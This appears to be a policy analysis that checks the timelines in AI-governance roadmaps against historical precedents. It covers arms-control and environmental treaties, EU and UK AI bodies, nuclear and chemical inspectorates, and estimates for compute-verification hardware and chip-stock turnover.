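| Hydropower, 2030 | What analysts expect if governments speed up, plus 5% | Roughly 40% above what they expect |
| Onshore wind and solar, 2030 | Existing capacity and 1.5 times the additions that analysts expect, plus 5% | Existing capacity and twice those additions, plus 10% |

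The limits for 2030 depend mostly on actual projects, because a dam or a nuclear plant takes at least about five years to plan and build. Counting only a fifth of the plans for carbon capture assumes that 80% will fail, which is between Kazlou and colleagues' two historical failure rates.

There are lower limits too. In the supplement to Riahi, Clarke and colleagues' *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, 315 of the 1,326 scenarios that report wind power have so little of it in 2030 that they raise major concern. They add wind power more slowly than the industry is already building it. A separate 2026 edition of the criteria, in the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Descriptions*, applies precedent more strictly, flagging any scenario in which forests expand by more than 10 million hectares a year in the near term, the highest rate on record.

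The 2035 and 2040 limits for carbon capture come from Kazlou and colleagues' optimistic case and are inconsistent with the 2030 limit. In the edition that Riahi and colleagues used, a scenario was flagged for medium concern in 2030 if it had more than 0.152 billion tonnes of carbon capture. A scenario could therefore have 0.15 billion tonnes in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2035 without being flagged. That is growth of 54% a year, faster than any rate in Kazlou and colleagues' table. The later limits are still based on the assumption that plans doubled by 2025. If carbon capture started from 0.15 billion tonnes in 2030 and grew like nuclear power, it would reach only about 2.4 billion tonnes in 2040, a little over half of the Consortium's limit.

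### Can anyone justify the lines?

All these thresholds can be criticised as arbitrary. A scenario in which wind power gains 19 points in a decade gets a medium rating, and one with 21 gets a high rating, although nothing changes at 20. Brutschin and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is scarce for some indicators, especially for changes in behaviour and emerging technologies. They take their limits on falling energy demand from Grubler and colleagues' low-energy scenario. Those limits reflect what one team of modellers assumed, so they can't show that such a fall has a precedent.

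The governance figures are also indirect. *The truth about co-benefits*, a feasibility assessment for Thailand, describes them as proxies for constraints that are hard to assess, and notes that other researchers have struggled to define feasibility concretely enough to use in a model.

Thresholds also go out of date. Bertram and colleagues recall earlier modelling which concluded that the world could stay below 2°C only if every country joined a fully coordinated effort from 2010. Countries did not do this, but 2°C is still within reach in the models because clean technology improved faster than the modellers expected.

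Adding up the ratings creates a further problem, which comes from the mathematics. To get one score for a scenario, Brutschin and colleagues take the geometric mean, which means multiplying the scores and taking the root. They chose it because it limits how far a good score in one area can make up for a bad one in another, as in the United Nations' Human Development Index. But in that index a high number is good, and here a high number is bad. Suppose low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3:

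| Scores under the five headings | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 1.32 |

The ordinary average ranks the two scenarios equally. The geometric mean ranks the first as easier, even though it contains an unprecedented step and the second contains only two moderately hard ones. If every step has to succeed, the first should rank as harder.

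The researchers mainly reply that they never meant the scores as verdicts. Brutschin and colleagues call their framework a tool for mapping areas of concern, and they published an online version in which users can change every threshold. In their tests, stricter thresholds could raise overall concern but did not change the pattern. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Guided Exploration* describes its assessments as "expert judgments, not objective facts". A panel reviews them every year after public consultation, and users can set their own limits.

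This is a good answer to the complaint about where the limits are set, because readers can see who set them and test whether a conclusion still holds when they change, as the conclusion about institutions did. But users can adjust the limits until a scenario they favour passes, so anyone who changes them should also report the result under the original limits.

Changing the thresholds does less to answer the complaint about adding up scores, because the average can still hide a single bad one. The simplest remedy is to keep the scores separate and report the worst one next to any average. This is also more useful for a backcast pathway, because the planner can see which step to work on.

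## How long treaties and laws have taken

Treaties have no growth rate, so the relevant measure is the time between events. Negotiators *adopt* a treaty when they agree on its final text. Governments can then sign it, which signals that they intend to join, and *ratify* it, which commits them and often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty *enters into force* when the number of governments specified in its text have ratified it.

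### Nine treaties and their dates

The table covers nine well-known attempts to write a treaty on weapons, the environment or health. The High Seas Treaty protects marine life outside national waters. The proposed fissile material treaty would stop countries from making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Each duration runs from the date governments began work on that particular treaty or formally agreed to begin. For unfinished attempts, it runs to 5 December 2026.

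| Treaty | Work began | Adopted | In force | Years to adoption | Years from adoption to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Fissile material treaty | December 1993 | No | No | 33, unfinished | |
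| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | No | 2.6 | 30, unfinished |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| High Seas Treaty | December 2017 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | No | 3.5 | 1.5, unfinished |

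The starting dates are the least certain part of these durations. *Chemical Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports 12 years of negotiations before the Chemical Weapons Convention, which puts the start in 1980. But OPCW (2020), from the organisation that enforces the convention, dates the first discussions in Geneva to 1968. The convention took 17 years to enter into force counting from 1980, or 29 counting from 1968.

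How long the NPT took depends on which of at least three starting points is used. Ireland first raised the issue of non-proliferation in October 1958, according to the United Nations' *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), a procedural history in Russian. The UN General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish call for a non-proliferation agreement in 1961. The United States submitted the first draft in August 1965, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Counted from these dates, the treaty took 11, 8 or 4.5 years. The checker should pick the start that matches the pathway's own. If a plan begins before governments have agreed to talk, the longer counts are the fairer comparison.

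### What the fast cases had in common

The landmine treaty is the fastest of the nine, at 2.4 years in total. Canada hosted a launch conference in October 1996, and 122 countries signed the finished treaty 14 months later, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* describes a "core group" of about ten friendly governments, including Austria, Norway and South Africa, that pushed for a treaty by the end of 1997. No particular country had to join, because any 40 ratifications would bring the ban into force. The United States, Russia and China had not signed by 2004, according to Congressional Digest's *The Ottawa Convention* (2004), and still have not joined. A treaty to halt large AI training runs could not follow this route, because it would be close to useless without the United States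 and China.

The Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed the big producers to take part. It was quick partly because 28 countries had already agreed on the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention required little of them beyond sharing information, but it gave the UN Environment Programme the power to start talks on a protocol. Two months later, British scientists published their evidence of an ozone hole over Antarctica. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the Vienna meeting with making immediate action possible. It also helped that few companies made the chemicals and that they expected to be able to sell substitutes. The protocol needed only 11 ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

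The Vienna Convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol under it, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's timeline. The convention took 3.5 years from adoption to entry into force, while the protocol took 1.3. An undemanding treaty is therefore not necessarily quick to ratify, and in this case governments may have seen no hurry.

The Paris Agreement also built on an earlier framework, the UN climate convention of 1992. It had a higher threshold for entering into force, 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions, but met it in under a year. Each country chose its own target, and the American president could join without a Senate vote. The talks took longer than the table suggests, because an earlier round began in Bali in 2007 and failed to produce a treaty in Copenhagen in 2009. Counting from Bali, the agreement took nine years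 to enter into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is at the slow end because of its entry rule. Negotiators finished the text in 2.6 years, faster than the NPT, but the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries have all ratified it. More than 170 countries have ratified it, but nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia, are not among them. The fissile material treaty has no text yet. The UN General Assembly called for it in 1993, but the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so a single government can hold up the talks, as Pakistan has for much of the time since.

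The most useful cases for a deal between two rival powers are probably the NPT and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which is not in the table. The main obstacle to the NPT was an American plan to share a nuclear force with NATO allies, which the Soviet Union would not accept. In autumn 1966 the two governments began private talks, and by the end of the year they had tentatively agreed on the treaty's basic provisions. The treaty entered into force more than three years later. The United States had to consult its allies, and countries without nuclear weapons wanted changes. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the Senate adjourned without voting on the treaty.

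American, British and Soviet negotiators began discussing a nuclear test ban in 1958 but got stuck on how many inspections it would need. In 1963, they took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, and it entered into force that October. They agreed quickly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. A plan that depends on inspectors therefore can't use the two weeks in Moscow as its precedent.

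These explanations come from treaties whose speed was already known, and almost any pattern would fit so few cases. They are better treated as hypotheses to test on other treaties.

### Why an average of finished treaties misleads

Six of the nine treaties have entered into force. Their median time from start to entry into force is 4.7 years, and the mean is 6.8 years. Both figures leave out the two slowest cases in the table, which have not finished. Including the unfinished cases at their present ages would not solve the problem, because those ages are only minimums. The pandemic agreement, for example, is five years old and still not in force.

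Statisticians call such a case censored: the process was still going on when the data ended, so only a minimum duration is known. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each censored case for as long as anyone has observed it:

S(t) = ∏(1 − d/n)

S(t) is the estimated share of cases still unfinished after t years. The formula has one factor for each moment up to t at which something finished. In each factor, n is the number of cases that had lasted that long without finishing, and d is the number that finished at that moment. For the nine treaties, measured from the start of work to entry into force, it gives:

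| Years since the start | Treaty that entered into force | n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Ottawa landmine treaty | 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3.8 | Montreal Protocol | 8 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4.5 | NPT | 7 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 4.9 | Paris Agreement | 6 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 8.1 | High Seas Treaty | 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 17 | Chemical Weapons Convention | 3 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

Between the fourth and fifth rows, n falls by two. The Paris Agreement drops out because it had finished, and the pandemic agreement because it is only five years old and so offers no evidence about later years. The test ban and the fissile material treaty stay in n throughout.

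The estimated median is 8.1 years, the first point at which S(t) is one half or less, compared with 4.7 years for finished treaties alone. Including unfinished treaties also lowers the estimated chance of finishing within five years from 67% (four of the six finished treaties) to 44%.

Nine cases are very few, though. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% range for that 44% would run from about 12% to 77%. The median is also too sensitive to the choice of cases to be a reliable check, since adding the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which took 4.9 years from the opening of talks in 1958, lowers it from 8.1 years to 4.9. Two findings depend less on which cases are included. None of these treaties took less than two years, and a sizeable minority were still unfinished after decades. Some roadmaps would need an AI treaty in force within nine months.

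Unlike ongoing attempts, abandoned ones should stay in n permanently. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put all nuclear resources under international ownership, came to nothing. Censoring it on the day negotiators gave up would wrongly treat it as if it would otherwise have done about as well as the remaining cases. Adding it to the nine and keeping it in n raises the share still unfinished after 17 years from 28% to 36%. Proposals that died before anyone outside a foreign ministry heard of them are much harder to count than a famous failure like this one, so even the corrected estimate is probably optimistic.

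### Checking a published average

Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns on intellectual property and access to knowledge, compiled a table of how long treaties took to enter into force after adoption. For 21 agreements in the table that were not mainly about intellectual property, the median was 1.86 years and the mean was 3.42 years.

The averages cover only 19 of the 21 treaties. They leave out a treaty on cultural heritage, because its entry gives only a year, and the 2005 Convention on Choice of Court Agreements, because the table marks it as "Not in force". The averages therefore exclude a slow treaty, since the 2005 convention entered into force in October 2015, after more than ten years.

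Two of the dates are also wrong. The table lists the landmine treaty as entering into force in 2009, which makes it the slowest of the 21 at 11.45 years. The correct date is 1 March 1999, as UNODA's *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* confirms. The Convention on Cybercrime took effect in July 2004, not January. With those dates corrected and the two missing treaties restored, the median returns to 1.86 years and the mean is about 3.2.

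So the median holds despite the errors, and the omission had little effect in this group. The cases missing from the list altogether matter more. The list begins at adoption, so it excludes negotiations that never produced a text, and it also omits the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The figures are a fair guide to how long ratification takes for the kind of treaty that governments generally want, but they don't measure how long it takes to agree on one.

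The same list can be used to test whether a low ratification threshold brings treaties into force sooner. Seven of the agreements needed five ratifications or fewer, and six of those were in force within 2.6 years. Of the 14 that needed 20 or more, three took over seven years, including the agreements on economic and social rights (nine years) and on the law of treaties (nearly eleven). But the typical high-threshold treaty was barely slower than the typical low-threshold one. The UN climate convention needed 50 ratifications and got them in 1.86 years, while the choice of court agreement needed only two and took ten years. A low threshold seems to prevent some of the long delays, as long as a few governments are keen to ratify.

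### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union.

Work on the Council of Europe's AI treaty began in 2019, when the Council asked a committee whether such a treaty was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 to draft it. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had a mandate from the EU's member states, so negotiations did not begin in earnest until spring 2023. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The process therefore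 took nearly five years counting from 2019, a little over two from 2022, or about one from spring 2023. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, gives 18 months.

Even the shortest count comes from an easy case. Javadi points out that mostly like-minded countries led the talks, and expects a UN treaty among governments with divergent worldviews to be harder. China took no part. The convention does not apply to national defence, and it lets its parties exempt activities that protect national security and choose how to deal with private companies. A treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems would have to settle these questions.

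The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed (Council of Europe, 2025). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It had a head start because it could meet its obligations through an existing law, the AI Act (eucrim, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state of the Council, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

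If all four had ratified on 5 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, 2.6 years after it opened for signature. The Convention on Cybercrime, another Council of Europe treaty that needed five ratifications, took the same time. The AI convention is therefore not unusually slow so far, but it will be if the other ratifications do not come soon.

Such dates are best taken from the depositary, the body that officially receives ratifications, which for the Council of Europe's AI convention is the Council itself. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the convention, giving it enough ratifications to enter into force on 1 November 2025. None of the three had ratified it, and France had not signed it. Anyone relying on the update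 would have recorded the convention as taking effect quickly when it was not yet in force.

### Laws on AI

One might expect laws to move faster than treaties, because a single legislature can act without waiting for foreign governments. The EU's AI Act is the fullest example so far, and how long it took depends heavily on what counts as the finish.

| Step | Date | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
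| European Commission proposes the law | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Law enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3.3 |
| Bans on a few practices apply | 2 February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses apply | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 6.6 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 7.3 |

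The two postponements come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, so lawmakers took about eight months to delay the duties, compared with more than three years to pass them.

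A precedent check should use the dates on which a law's duties actually applied, because scheduled dates can change. In 2025, the EU AI Act's official schedule still implied 5.3 years from proposal to the first high-risk duties. It now implies 6.6 years, and the case remains censored until December 2027, when those duties are due to apply. The Act's prohibitions applied much sooner, six months after entry into force, presumably because a company can stop a banned practice without waiting for technical standards or assessors. A roadmap that relies on a simple ban therefore has a faster precedent than one that relies on audits.

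The United States has no comparable law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, described three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

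The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and has to start again. If a new version of the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 July 2027, which would be fast for a contested bill, most of its measures would begin in January 2029. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, more than a year earlier. Shorter start-up periods in the bill would help only if the new regulator could hire its staff and write its rules in the time left.

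## How long agencies and inspection systems have taken to build

An agency can exist in law for years before it can do its job. The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, but the office could not enforce the EU's rules on the makers of general-purpose AI models until August 2026. A roadmap that calls for "an inspectorate by 2035" could mean any of four stages, and the checker has to pick one:

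1. *Legal existence*, when a treaty, law or official decision creates the body.
2. *First staff and budget*.
3. *First inspection*, when the body first uses its powers at a real site.
4. *Full coverage*, when it checks everything that its founders wanted it to check.

### Nuclear inspectors

American, British and Canadian leaders first publicly proposed nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, in November 1945 (Fischer, 2007). President Eisenhower called for an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957. According to Fischer in *Looking back*, Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for it, the chief one being to shrink the American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. None of the four seemed achievable soon when the agency opened.

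Inspection started slowly too. In 1959 the safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, but no inspectors, no budget of its own and no facilities to inspect (IAEA 1987). A Japanese research reactor became the first facility under safeguards that year, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The agency's first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway.

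The NPT then greatly expanded the agency's work by requiring members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The first of these comprehensive agreements took effect in 1972. Inspectors still mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member whose declared sites they had been visiting, had run a secret weapons programme. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but only in countries that accept it.

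The IAEA now has more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards and about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The agency reached its first comprehensive safeguards agreement 15 years after it legally came into existence, and gained a legal tool for finding hidden sites 25 years after that.

### Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and missiles

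The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) started much faster after its convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, but a Preparatory Commission had been laying the groundwork since 1993, according to the OPCW. The first conference of its members declared it fully operational in May, and inspectors made their first visits in June. Leklem reported in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* that the conference approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already taken. The first inspection came five weeks after entry into force but 4.8 years after negotiators finished the text. Using the five weeks as a precedent for a new inspectorate would understate the start-up time by a factor of nearly fifty.

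The description "fully operational" also overstated the organisation's readiness. It opened a training programme for inspectors in January 1998 and did not announce an "exponential increase" in their numbers until that July. After ten years, inspectors had carried out more than 2,800 inspections in 77 countries (openDemocracy).

Governments have built most of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although the treaty is still not in force. A preparatory commission set up in November 1996 planned 337 stations and laboratories to detect the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions, and about 90% of them were working to the required standard by the early 2020s. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments can install instruments and train staff while they wait for ratifications, but on-site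 inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

The fastest case involved only two governments. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in December 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. The United States created an inspection agency in January 1988, the treaty entered into force in June, and each side began inspecting the other's bases in July. By the end of August they had checked the declared sites. In support of their draft AI treaty, Scher and colleagues point out that START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons, also led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

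| Inspectorate | Clock starts | Legal existence | First inspection | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Speech, December 1953 | July 1957 (3.6 years) | 1962 (about 8 years) | First comprehensive agreement, 1972 (18 years); Additional Protocol, 1997 (43 years) |
| Chemical weapons | Finished text, September 1992 | April 1997 (4.7 years) | June 1997 (4.8 years) | 77 countries inspected by 2007 (about 15 years) |
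| Test-ban network | Finished text, September 1996 | November 1996 (0.2 years) | None until the treaty is in force | About 90% of stations by the early 2020s (about 25 years) |
| American missile inspectors | Signature, December 1987 | January 1988 (0.1 years) | July 1988 (0.6 years) | Declared sites, August 1988 (0.7 years) |

The missile inspections may be the best precedent for a deal between the United States and China that covers the largest data centres. But the American and Soviet governments had been negotiating on and off since 1981, and they had listed their sites in the treaty, so inspectors only had to count large objects in known places. Searching for small clusters of AI chips would be closer to the IAEA's problem in Iraq.

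The table includes only inspectorates that got started, so it has survivorship bias. The treaty banning biological weapons has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectorate. Governments spent six years negotiating one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Biological weapons are arguably the closer comparison for AI in one respect, because the equipment for making them also has many legitimate uses and can fit in an ordinary building.

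### The British and European AI bodies

The United Kingdom turned a government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and now has more than 100, which is growth of at least 60% a year. That rate would be enough for the hypothetical inspectorate to reach 800 people by the end of 2035, which requires 41% a year, but is far short of the 700% a year required to reach that size by the end of 2027.

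The institute had advantages that an international body might lack. It began with £100 million, over double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It also tests AI models by agreement with their developers, so it didn't have to wait for legal powers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. This takes skill but is much easier to arrange than a visit to a rival country's data centre.

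The EU's AI Office has grown more slowly.

| Date | EU AI Office |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | A Commission decision creates the office (OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026)) |
| May 2024 | The Commission plans for more than 140 staff |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models apply, but the office cannot yet enforce them |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*) |
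| August 2026 | Enforcement begins (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)) |

The EU AI Office reached its planned size in about two years, but only about 35 of its staff work on enforcement, according to a critic quoted by Tech Policy Press. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding another 38, while Tech Policy Press describes those posts as proposed. Anyone testing a pathway should treat announced posts like announced carbon capture plants and count only the ones that exist. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

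### Checks on AI that could start now

An AI inspectorate would need tools to verify compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorts their checks by purpose. Some monitor what known chips are doing, some track new chips as they leave the factory, and others look for hidden chips.

Governments could start much of the work of verifying an AI agreement with existing means. They could declare their data centres, let inspectors count a random sample of the chips inside, and install cameras to check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that such inspections could begin immediately. They estimate that a register of who owns which chips, and where the chips are, would take less than a year. Cloud companies already record which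 customers use which chips for billing.

Human sources need little preparation either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. How well these three work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever ordered it.

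An inspector can't reliably determine what a chip is computing with these methods. A power meter can show that a building is drawing as much electricity as a large training run, but a climate simulation can produce a similar reading. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power and network use, but nobody was trying to fool the software.

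The crudest solution is to switch the chips off, which inspectors can easily confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a dependable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place. A treaty that shuts down large clusters therefore needs much less new technology than one that lets them keep running under supervision. But more than a billion people use AI services that run on such clusters, so few governments would want to turn them all off. Most would want to allow ordinary use and forbid large training runs, which requires better instruments.

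### Checks that need new hardware

Several designs would let inspectors tell permitted work from forbidden work without seeing a company's secrets:

- A *network tap* copies the data passing between chips, so that a trusted computer can compare it with the work that the operator has declared.
- *Compute accounting* adds up all the work that the chips could have done and subtracts what inspectors have confirmed, for instance by rerunning samples of it. If too little is left over for a large training run, there was no violation.
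- An *on-chip meter* counts a chip's operations and could stop the chip when it has used up its allowance.
- *Location checks* time how quickly a chip answers a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres.

The location check sounds nearly ready, and Ansari cites an estimate that a basic version would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make another computer answer for the missing chip. They doubt that present chips could protect the key from the best-equipped states.

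| Check | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Can start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Register of chips | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location checks secure against states | At least 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processor in a sealed case beside each chip | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices on chips | 2–5 years to develop, 1–2 more to fit | Scher and colleagues |
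| On-chip meter | 1.5–4 years to develop, 4 more to spread | Ansari, citing Aarne and colleagues |
| Proof of which training run produced a model | Still needs research, no duration given | Ansari |

The disagreement is partly about the opponent, which Scher and Thiergart assume is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Ansari thinks hardware need not be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can later find evidence of a break-in. The IAEA relies on the same principle when it seals nuclear material, and its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. This lower standard should be quicker to meet, though no one has tested that on AI chips.

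All these estimates are inside views, and the record so far is not encouraging. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, so a one- to two-year project that started then should be finished by now. In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had built the leading designs for an on-chip meter or tested them against physical attack. The network tap design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), published two months later, was still a schematic. The estimates seem to count from the day a government or chip company seriously starts work, and a pathway should count from that day too.

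Adding up Ansari's figures gives 5.5 to 8 years for on-chip meters, so a project that starts at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The plan relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which lets governments insist on the new design. Ansari expects that leverage to fade between 2032 and 2036.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement would fail first on hidden chips, which are harder to find in smaller clusters. Known chips stay under watch however strict the rules become, and new ones have to pass through a handful of factories.

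At the time of their analysis, researchers working from public sources had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the data centres holding only 15%. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. This doesn't mean anyone was deliberately hiding them, and an intelligence agency would know more. But if a register missed just 1% of the world's chips, it would omit about 200,000, enough for more than 12,000 clusters of 16.

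Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues' treaty would cover clusters about 600 times smaller. To find sites too small for satellites to spot reliably, inspectors would depend on sales records and informants, and small sites have fewer of both.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Even if nobody finds every old chip, fast growth in the industry helps, because new chips soon make up most of the total. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every d months. Then t months ago the stock was 2^(−t/d) of what it is today. Chips older than t months cannot amount to more than that, and they amount to less if some have worn out. So

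share of the stock made in the last t months ≥ 1 − 2^(−t/d)

With d = 10 and t = 30, the stock has doubled three times, so old chips make up at most 12.5% of it and new ones at least 87.5%.

Recent growth has been a little faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a collection of short analyses of AI trends, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. This measures additions to the stock, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which is a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 7.6 months. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed once, and the table includes a slower case in case it slows again.

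| Time since every new chip came with a monitoring device | Stock doubles every 7.6 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| 24 months | 89% | 84% | 75% |
| 30 months | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 48 months | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The four years that Ansari allows for on-chip meters to spread would cover nearly the whole stock at any of these rates. At the current rate, 90% coverage would take two and a half years, which would reduce the total for the meter to between 4 and 6.5 years. Both periods begin only when every new chip includes the meter, not when engineers finish the first prototype.

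The formula gives percentages, which can be misleading here. If monitored chips make up 90% of the stock after 30 months, the other 10% is everything that existed at the start, provided it all still works. That hardware is what companies use to train today's most capable models. If the computing needed to train an AI keeps falling threefold a year, after two and a half years those old chips could do work that would take about 16 times as many of them today. The formula also counts computing power, not machines. Old chips are weaker, so they would make up more than 10% of the devices that inspectors have to find.

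It also assumes that every manufacturer in every country fits the device and that no chips go missing. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. China's customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia's recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A deal between those two countries alone would therefore miss about 18%, unless they also controlled what the factories sold to everyone else.

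A more serious difficulty is that a roadmap can't count on both rapid chip turnover and a treaty that freezes production. Old chips matter less over time only while companies keep buying new ones in growing numbers, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including Scher and colleagues' draft, would cap chip production. If governments froze production a year after the first monitored chips went on sale, those chips would make up about 60% of the stock, assuming the current growth rate until then. That share would rise only as old chips wore out. Inspectors would have to find the remaining 40% and fit devices to them, or switch them off.

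## How long research breakthroughs have taken

All three AI roadmaps depend on alignment research finding a way to keep a superintelligence's goals in line with human interests. Nobody yet knows how to do this, whereas governments already know how to hire inspectors and put cameras in buildings. *AI 2040* sets the tightest deadline, giving researchers until 2040.

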